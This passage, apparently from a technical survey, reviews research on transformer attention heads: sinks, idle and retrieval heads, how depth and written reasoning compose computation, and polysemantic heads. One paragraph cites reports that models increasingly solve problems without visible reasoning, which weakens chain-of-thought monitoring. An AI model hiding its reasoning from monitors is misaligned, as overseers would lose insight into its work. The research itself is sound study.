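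Learned sinks do not always replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that heads in the middle layers of GPT-OSS still attend heavily to it. The paper's explanation is that the learned sink has no value vector, so it cannot supply constant information that a head might add. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports a test of a similar sink in which some heads used it while others kept using the first token, so the final design omits it. These results suggest that some heads use the first token as more than a way to do nothing.

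### How many heads are idle

A head that rests on the first token may still contribute to a model's accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of identifying idle heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could switch off 12.18% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original, but only 4.61% when they selected heads solely by their attention to the first token.

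The most reliable sign of idleness was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. A head's output can be small because it attends to several tokens with small value vectors, which its attention pattern alone would not show. Conversely, a head that gives the first token most of its weight can still add something useful with the rest. The difference between the two measures was largest in the OLMo models. In one, the best measure identified 20.60% of heads as idle, while attention to the first token identified only 2.14%. In three of the 14 models, attention to the first token worked slightly better than any other measure.

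In Llama 3.1 8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off 17% of heads within the 1% limit, although 46% had passed Barbero and colleagues' test for a strong sink. Engineers could not simply delete 17% of the heads, because the researchers chose which heads to switch off separately for each input, and a head that was idle on one question could be active on the next. They also measured the effect mainly on multiple-choice questions, which would not reveal a head needed only for code or for copying a long passage.

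### Heads that retrieve

Researchers often test long-text retrieval by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack", and asking about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needles such as a sentence that recommends eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park when the sun is out. They counted a head as copying a token if its highest weight fell on that token in the needle just as the model was producing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

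$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The number of retrieval heads may not depend much on how many heads a model has. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of the same size that have either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wide heads had about as many retrieval heads as those with narrow heads and were better at retrieval.

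When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. With only the strongest retrieval heads removed, a model often recovered part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more removed, its answers were fluent but made up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In Mistral 7B, removing retrieval heads also reduced the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

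The effect of removing retrieval heads on other tasks depended on whether the model had to look back at the text. Mistral's performance changed little when it answered general-knowledge or maths questions directly, but fell substantially when it wrote out its reasoning first, probably because each step draws on the question and on earlier steps.

Models sometimes invented answers without any intervention, and when they did, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the attention sink, instead of the needle. This is a correlation, and the heads may have attended to the first token because earlier layers had failed to identify what to retrieve.

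Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, since both copy from earlier text. *HeadMem* (2026) selects heads by how they match the tokens of a question. In a Llama model, the 16 selected heads had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the others. Switching them off lowered the score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4, while switching off random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. In Qwen2.5, however, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself, not the one after it. In all the models, the selected heads missed evidence that shared no tokens with the question.

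### Retrieval when the wording differs

Wu and colleagues' score is also limited because it counts only literal copying. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write information that raises the logit of "Yuki". The score would not count this, because the token the head attends to is not the one the model produces. *DySCO* (2026) instead selects heads by how much they attend to relevant passages in realistic tasks, but this also measures only where a head attends.

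Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured what heads write. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much each source token $j$ adds to the logit of the correct answer $y$ through a given head:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O\, u_y$$

where $u_y$ is the column of the output matrix that belongs to $y$. The head's score is its contribution from the needle minus its contribution from an equal length of ordinary text:

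$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The needle has $n$ tokens and the whole text has $N$. Gema and colleagues average $S$ over the positions where the model produces the answer. In their illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes nothing to "Yuki", while another puts 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" and contributes 1.3 to "Yuki". LOCOS selects the second head, whereas measures based on attention would select the first.

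They tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few or no words. To disable a head, they replaced its queries with an average query, so the head no longer responded to the current token. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Qwen3-8B, which measure overlap with the correct answer. The score was 0.401 with all heads intact.

| Heads disabled | 5 heads | 50 heads |
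|---|---|---|
| Highest LOCOS scores | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Highest retrieval scores on the literal needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads also lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model must track objects through a long story. The model could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts from training, so disabling these heads had not broken the model as a whole.

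Gema and colleagues tested whether disabling any heads that write towards the answer would hurt performance. They disabled heads that contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle, and performance stayed near normal. They also repeated the comparison between needle and ordinary text using attention weights alone. Disabling 50 heads chosen this way left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, so both the comparison and the measurement of what heads write contributed to the result.

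The advantage was less consistent in other models. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found heads whose removal did more damage. On MuSiQue, the heads with high literal retrieval scores mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. Disabling the LOCOS heads also impaired literal retrieval in five of the six models, so these heads are not used only for retrieval by meaning.

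The evidence supports the group as a whole, not each head in it. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten. LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can miss a head whose output is used by later heads.

### Whether the same heads retrieve every time

Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-text version of Llama 2 7B copied at least one token in every test, while weaker retrieval heads were active only for certain tokens or texts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid random strings of characters in long texts and recorded which heads copied each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at some point, but only about 13 copied any given token.

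Lin and colleagues stress how little these heads overlap with a fixed list of the 20 strongest. They report an average Jaccard index of 0.35, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. But with 13 active heads and 20 on the list, the index can't exceed 0.65, and 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of the 13 active heads are on the list. By the same rough calculation, about six of the 13 stay active for the next token. The fixed list therefore covers much of the copying but misses heads that matter only occasionally.

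To test whether those heads matter, Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token, identified the heads that had copied it, and made the model try again without them. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of heads, on average, from the fixed list, both on the needle test and on questions that combine several facts. The comparison favours the changing set because the researchers chose it after seeing which token the model would produce. In a more practical test, they used five heads to select passages for the model to read. Llama 3.1 8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly with heads chosen anew at each step and 39.8% with a fixed set, but Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed set.

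The ranking of heads is much more stable when averaged over many texts. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the 30 strongest retrieval heads while a model trained on long texts. Of these, 24 kept their place through the first 20 billion tokens, and the overlap stayed above 93% at later stages. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) reports that the eight best heads in one layer were the same for two sets of questions, once the ranking used enough examples.

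The difference between a stable ranking and changing activity matters for saving memory. *DuoAttention* (2024) stores all keys and values for retrieval heads, but only those of the attention sinks and recent tokens for the other heads. This works as long as the other heads don't need the tokens in between. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that preserving a fixed set of retrieval heads works well for tasks that mainly require recall, but can miss important heads in other tasks. Even for a single input, the heads that matter most can change when the model moves from reading the prompt to writing the answer.

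## What stacking layers achieves: building on earlier results or refining a guess (2021 to 2026)

To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in one pass through its layers, a model could find Jennifer's instructor in an early layer and use that result to find the instructor's teacher in a later one. When a model continues "Beats Music is owned by", the middle layers might already favour "Apple", and the remaining layers might only refine that guess by raising its logit further.

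Language models both build on earlier results and refine guesses. An induction head needs the output of an earlier head, which is called composition, while negative name movers adjust the logit of a name that other heads have already selected. Researchers disagree about which process occupies most layers in a deep model and whether models build longer chains of results for harder questions.

### Attention without the residual stream

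Stacking attention layers on their own achieves very little. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a transformer without MLPs in which each layer's output replaces the tokens' vectors instead of being added to them. They proved that the vectors can become almost identical within a few layers. Let $\rho_l$ measure how far the vectors are from all being the same after layer $l$. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers,

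$$\rho_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \rho_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the heads' matrices. The 3 appears because differences between tokens enter an attention head in the queries, the keys and the values. If the vectors are similar, all tokens get similar weights and also mix similar values. Suppose the bracket equals 1 and $\rho_0$ is 0.5. The limit is then 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

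The residual stream prevents the collapse by giving every starting vector a direct path to the last layer. MLPs can slow the collapse, and normalisation makes no difference. When Dong and colleagues removed the direct paths from BERT and two similar models, the tokens' vectors quickly became alike even though the MLPs remained. They caution that these MLPs were receiving inputs unlike those seen in training.

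Dong and colleagues also measured how much paths of different lengths contribute in small six-layer models. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorising labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding the outer points of a set. Longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks, which fits the refinement account.

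But a short path can still depend on earlier layers. In the induction circuit, the word "Dursley" reaches the second "Mr" through one head, so the path has length one. That head finds "Dursley" only because an earlier head has marked it. The path's length counts the heads that the copied information went through, but not the heads that helped set the attention weights.

### How many layers a chain of look-ups needs

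Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer must be very large to do induction. In the text "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?", the model has to output the token that followed the first "?", which is 1. The first "?" could have come before any token in an even position, so any of those tokens could have been the answer.

As in the "Mr Dursley" example, the keys and values in a first layer carry no information about the preceding token, so each head blends all the possible answers in the same proportions, wherever the first "?" is. Together, the heads' blends must contain enough information to recover any of the answers. If the layer has $h$ heads of dimension $m$ and stores each number in $p$ bits, the product $hmp$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model needs only one head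 per layer, a fixed dimension, and a $p$ that grows with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem doesn't rule out induction in a single layer as large as one of GPT-3's, although training may not find a way to do it. With 96 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, such a layer has a product of about 197,000, far more than GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a similar result for combining two functions, such as "teacher of" and "instructor of". That result also applies only to a single layer, and only when the number of possible people is large compared with the layer's size.

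A longer chain repeats the look-up. In the text "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the last "a" leads to the "b" that followed the previous "a". That "b" leads to the "c" that followed the "b" before it, so the answer after two hops is "c". Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough for $k$ hops, so the number of layers can grow much more slowly than the number of hops.

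Far fewer layers are enough because the model works on all positions at once. If every position already stores a pointer to the position one hop away, a head can follow that pointer and copy the pointer stored there, which leads two hops away. The next layer can repeat this with the new pointers to reach four hops, and the layer after that can reach eight.

In experiments, small models with four, five and six layers learned to follow chains of up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also matched the intermediate pointers. These models clearly built on earlier results, but the researchers had trained them only on this task.

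Proving that fewer layers are not enough is harder. Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, Sanford and colleagues showed that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$ when the heads are small compared with $k$. The conjecture is that computers with limited memory need about $\log N$ rounds of communication to distinguish one ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points each.

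*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the first lower bound for several layers that needs no such conjecture. It proves that a model with $L$ layers cannot perform a certain sequence of $L$ function look-ups if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the number of bits and $n$ the length of the text. With two layers, the right side is the 256th root of $n$, which is only about 1.06 for a million tokens. The theorem establishes that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't apply to any realistic model.

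### Chains of facts from training

In the question about Jennifer, the links are facts the model learned in training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved a lower bound for questions of this form:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $k$ is the number of relations in the question and $d$ is the width of the token's vector. The bound holds for the hardest sets of relations, and only if there are at least $k+2$ people. It also assumes the attention weights do not depend on which person the question names. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way such a dependence would help.

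The name "Jennifer" comes after the relations, so the causal mask prevents the earlier tokens from using it. They can combine "teacher of" and "instructor of" in advance, but the combination must give the right answer for every person. The heads must therefore pass enough information to the last few tokens to specify the whole combined relation. For some sets of relations, the information needed grows in proportion to $k$, so at least one of $L$, $p$, $d$ and $H$ must grow too. The pointer method does not avoid this requirement, because a pointer is a single position while a combined relation is a full table of people.

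For a model as wide as GPT-2 small that uses 16-bit numbers, the formula requires a second layer only when a question has more than about 1.2 million relations. Like the previous theorem, it is more informative about how the required depth grows than about how much depth real questions need.

Yao and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 small on invented facts about 500 people, with 20 kinds of relation, and on questions that combined these facts. With enough training questions, the models answered new questions that chained two, three or four relations almost perfectly.

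The researchers then used activation patching on the residual stream at the last token of four-relation questions, and found that each look-up in these models used the result of the one before. Changing the information about the first person in the chain had the most effect in the first layer. For the second person, the effect was mainly in the second and third layers, and for later people it was in later layers still.

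This ability required a lot of data. The two-relation task took 20,000 training questions, the three-relation task about 10 times as many and the four-relation task about 100 times as many. Training on shorter questions first reduced the requirement for the four-relation task to 5 times as many. Ordinary text may not contain enough questions of this kind, which could be one reason general language models show less sign of such chains.

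### What the layers of Llama 3.1 70B do

Csordás and colleagues ran several tests, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, and concluded that current models mostly use extra layers for smaller steps.

They first measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream relative to what is already there:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert z_l \rVert}$$

As before, $z_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of its attention part and MLP. On ten school-level maths problems, the ratio of output size to stream size was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The ratio is weak evidence by itself because the stream vector grows as layers add to it, so the ratio would shrink from layer to layer even if the outputs stayed the same size.

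The direction of the additions also changed near the middle. Most layers in the first half partly cancelled what was in the stream. Later layers added vectors that pointed more in the same direction as the stream, which strengthens what is already there.

The next test skipped a layer and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered about as much to the model's final predictions as the early ones, so the late layers appear to do useful work mostly independently of one another.

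Csordás and colleagues tested how a layer affects later tokens by skipping it only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring what changed after that position. In this test, skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few layers near the top. They also used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the stream at each layer to get a prediction, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". These predictions began to approach the final ones at about the same depth, near the middle of the model.

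If a model answers complex questions by building on intermediate results, questions with more steps should make more use of its later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

$$D = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on the computation at later tokens. The score rises when later layers matter more. It did not rise with the number of facts that a question combined, or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. In a simple calculation, Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers until about the middle of its layers, with no sign that it needed those for later steps at a later stage.

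Finally, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the smaller model matched the middle of the larger one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new computations after completing those of the smaller model, its last layers should have had no good match. The result suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, although it could still compute something extra at every depth.

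The transformer design does not force models to work this way. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, the models used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answer, not the question as well, and strongest in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the problems mostly did not produce this effect. Training on general text may therefore favour refinement, because much of that text is hard to predict and a model gains by adjusting its probabilities.

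Extra layers can still help by refining a guess. Across 132 open models, deeper ones generally scored better on standard tests, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other measures of size.

### Measuring effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops building and starts refining, and they located this point in three ways:

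- The stream measure takes the layer where additions begin to strengthen the stream instead of cancelling parts of it.
- The divergence measure takes the layer where the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- The overlap measure takes the layer where the five likeliest tokens begin to overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The table shows the results on school-level maths problems as a share of all layers. The reasoning models are versions that DeepSeek trained to write long solutions before answering.

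| Model | Stream | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1.5B reasoning | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 7B base | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 7B reasoning | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 14B base | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 14B reasoning | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 32B base | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 32B reasoning | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays at a roughly constant share of the layers as models grow, and that reasoning models do not use more of their depth for each token. Harder tasks did not consistently increase effective depth either. In the 32B base model, the stream measure was 0.69 for completing everyday descriptions and 0.73 for a difficult maths contest, while the divergence measure was 0.95 for the descriptions and 0.94 for the contest.

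The three measures give different estimates of how much of a model is left for refinement. In the 32B base model on maths problems, refinement would take up about a quarter of the layers by the first measure and less than a tenth by the other two. The value of 0.07 for one small model shows that a measure can fail completely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures based on the logit lens are somewhat unstable. The logit lens can also miss a result that a model has already computed but does not yet represent in a form the output matrix can decode.

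### Whether longer chains use more layers

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a controllable number of steps. A short story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. It then ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to continue with "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 such family links, and every answer was a single token, so the model could not write out any steps.

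In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens showed the correct answer beginning to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did poorly on the task, and a model that is guessing doesn't produce a chain of results to detect.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and used activation patching to follow the information about it. In longer stories, this information generally spread from the changed word to other tokens in earlier layers than in shorter stories. It also began to reach the last token earlier, leaving more layers to combine it with the rest. Only the first result held in a second set of stories with more varied relations. The researchers describe the evidence from these pretrained models as limited.

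The evidence was clearer after the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they adjusted all the matrices, answers to longer chains appeared later in the stack, and the models used more layers to combine information from different tokens in those chains. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 links. When the researchers made only limited changes to the attention parts, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. These models also used more layers to combine information in longer chains, but the logit lens showed their answers at similar depths regardless of chain length.

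These results partly conflict with the two earlier studies. Curth and colleagues attribute the conflict with Hu and colleagues to how the latter defined difficulty and measured depth. Everyday descriptions and contest problems differ in many ways besides the number of steps. Hu and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in an answer, many of which may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

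The depth score that Csordás and colleagues used could miss the pattern in the family stories for two other reasons. It measures how a layer affects later tokens, but the model may work out a one-token answer at the last token itself. The score is also an average of layer numbers. If a model starts combining information in layer 10 instead of layer 15 and still finishes in layer 25, it uses five more layers, but the average goes down. A flat score is therefore good evidence that harder problems do not shift the work to later layers, but weaker evidence that the model does not use more layers for them.

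### Writing out steps as extra depth

A model can also gain depth by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought. If it writes "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", the next pass can start with "Robert" in layer 1 and use all the layers to find Robert's teacher. If it doesn't write this down, the second look-up can use only the layers left after the first. A chain of $T$ tokens adds $T$ passes, each of which can use the tokens chosen before it.

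Writing out intermediate steps can also reduce the size a model needs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of $k$ relations among $N$ people, with $R$ kinds of relation. The models without written steps had $k$ layers and needed either MLPs whose width grows with $NR$, the number of facts, or token vectors whose width grows with $R^k$, which is 160,000 for 20 kinds of relation and four steps. A one-layer model that writes out each intermediate person can answer a chain of any length with vectors whose width grows only as $R \log N + k$.

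But layers and written tokens are not always interchangeable. Sanford and colleagues' model needs six layers and no written tokens for the pointer task with 16 hops. They proved that a one-layer model must write at least 16 tokens for this task unless it is very wide compared with the length of the text. The six-layer model takes fewer steps because it follows pointers at many positions at once, while a written chain follows them one at a time.

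He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, examined what a model can do without its written reasoning. They treat one pass through the model as a circuit whose depth is fixed but whose width can grow with the length of the text. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any such circuit of reasonable size can reach. They proved that if someone replaces a model's written reasoning with text that does not depend on it, such as filler words, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, no matter how the model was trained.

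In their main example, the task is to follow a series of rotations and name the final orientation out of 60 possibilities. They draw on earlier work on circuits to show that accuracy on long series is capped at almost exactly 1 in 60, the same as guessing. But small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved series of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers erased what the models had written, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

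Models trained to answer without writing out intermediate steps could follow only about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models did build results across layers, and each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations they could follow.

The researchers also gave the task to open reasoning models and tested them on maths problems. Erasing the written reasoning lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points in four models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on one harder contest and 69 on another. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens was as harmful as erasing it. By the end of the reasoning, the model mostly needs to find the sentence that contains the answer.

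These losses show that the models relied on what they had written, but they don't show that one pass could never have found the answers. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the four-rotation problems with its reasoning intact and at most 3% without it. Yet a four-layer transformer trained for the task could follow about 30 rotations in one pass. Qwen3-32B has many more layers, so its failure on four rotations reflects what it learned to do in one pass, not a limit on depth. The ceilings apply when inputs keep getting longer while the model stays the same size, so they don't determine what a larger model can do with a problem of a given length.

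Larger models did solve more problems without written reasoning. On MATH-500, accuracy after the reasoning was erased ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest in the largest model, although the loss from erasing it stayed about the same. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

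A model that answers harder questions without writing out its reasoning may be building longer chains of results across its layers. It may also have memorised more intermediate facts, so that it needs fewer steps, or learned to do more of the work in parallel at different tokens. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from accuracy alone. They would need to repeat the layer-skipping and patching experiments on the newer models, using problems with a known number of steps that the models can solve in a single pass.

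## Whether a head has one job: splitting attention into smaller parts (2023 to 2026)

Names such as "induction head" and "name mover" usually come from studies of one kind of text, and the same head may do something else in other texts. Gould and colleagues found, for example, that successor heads could also complete acronyms and copy words. Researchers call a head with several unrelated functions polysemantic. Several heads may also share one function that can't be seen in any single head, a hypothesis known as attention superposition. If either is common, a head is the wrong unit for explaining what an attention layer does.

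### A head with three functions

Luger and colleagues, who had used HeadVis to trace the rhyme-matching head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied other heads in that model, including an early one from the line-breaking study. This head attends from each line break to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. They found that it has two other jobs. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, as from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also attends between the pieces of long words, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

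Behaviours that look different to a reader could still be a single operation inside the head. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, in the keys and in the outputs. This is fairly good evidence that the head is polysemantic. A stricter test, which the researchers have not yet done, would be to build three heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original.

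Even the head's year-related function was narrower than it seemed. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only when the year was between 1000 and 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor its features had suggested such a limit.

### A head with one general function

Another head in the same model seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions. Just before the model answered, the head attended to the correct option and copied its label. But multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, and none of the texts that activated the head most strongly contained one. The head was also active just before the model named the sentiment of a passage or the next speaker in a dialogue.

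In all these cases, the OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched a query feature for "about to produce this kind of content" with a key feature that marked the relevant content. These features differed from case to case. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment.

To test whether these were separate functions, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave similar keys. They found other markers of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together, so the head treats them alike. In the early head, by contrast, features for years landed only near other features for years in the same test.

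Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head's only function is to copy content that earlier parts of the model have marked as relevant. They are not certain, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

### Attending to the one that doesn't belong

A third head, in the middle layers, attended mostly between places and people. It attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, when one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the city outside that country than to any of the other four.

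The head's matrices explain this result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head turned the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives a country's own cities low scores, which leaves more weight for the foreign city.

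In ordinary text, the pattern was harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The words alone don't explain this, but the vector at "a" contained features related to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written those features there. The later head was responding to them rather than to the word itself. This is key composition, the mechanism that also lets an induction head find "Dursley".

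When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, clearly higher than for Zambia but far below Ivory Coast, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the head's behaviour. Luger and colleagues also found examples unrelated to places, and they consider their account of this head incomplete.

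### Polysemantic heads and attention superposition

An MLP neuron can also be polysemantic, but it produces only a single number, which scales one fixed vector. Suppose a neuron responds to both years and French words, and its vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). It adds a multiple of this vector in either case, so its output alone doesn't determine which of the two occurred. Later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons that respond to just one of them, or to a different mixture, and the information is then in superposition.

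A head can write in many directions. For example, it could add (1, 0, 0) for a year and (0, 1, 0) for a split word, and a later layer could tell them apart by reading the first or the second entry. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore have several functions without superposition. They have not determined whether their three-function head works this way.

Attention superposition requires several heads. For example, one head might add the vector $v$ in situations P and Q, while another adds $v$ in P and $-v$ in Q. Together they add $2v$ in P and nothing in Q, so the layer responds only to P, although each head responds to both situations. Someone who studied the heads separately would describe two polysemantic heads and miss the simple function they perform together.

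Researchers at Anthropic have built small artificial models with this property, but it is less clear whether real language models have it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of it in an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which 100,000 features move information, each using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they limited every feature to one head's pattern, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, describing the values from two layers together took about half as many active features as describing each layer separately, which suggests that some functions extend across layers.

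These notes were informal, and Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example in a real large language model. That is compatible with the earlier experiment, which showed that mixtures of heads work better on average across many features. A confirmed example would be a specific behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that jointly count characters for line breaking don't qualify, because each can be understood separately. Heads that do similar jobs, like the several induction heads in one layer, might also make a mixture fit better without any superposition.

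### Splitting the output into features

Several methods try to replace heads with better units. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and describes each vector as a sum of only a few of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the value mixtures of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. If $z$ is the joined vector, then

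$$z = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Because each head supplies its own block of $z$, each direction $d_i$ can be cut into one piece per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's piece divided by the total length of all the pieces:

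$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a feature has pieces of length 3 and 1 in two heads and nothing in the others, 75% of it belongs to the first head and 25% to the second. A feature can therefore come from several heads, and one head can contribute to many features.

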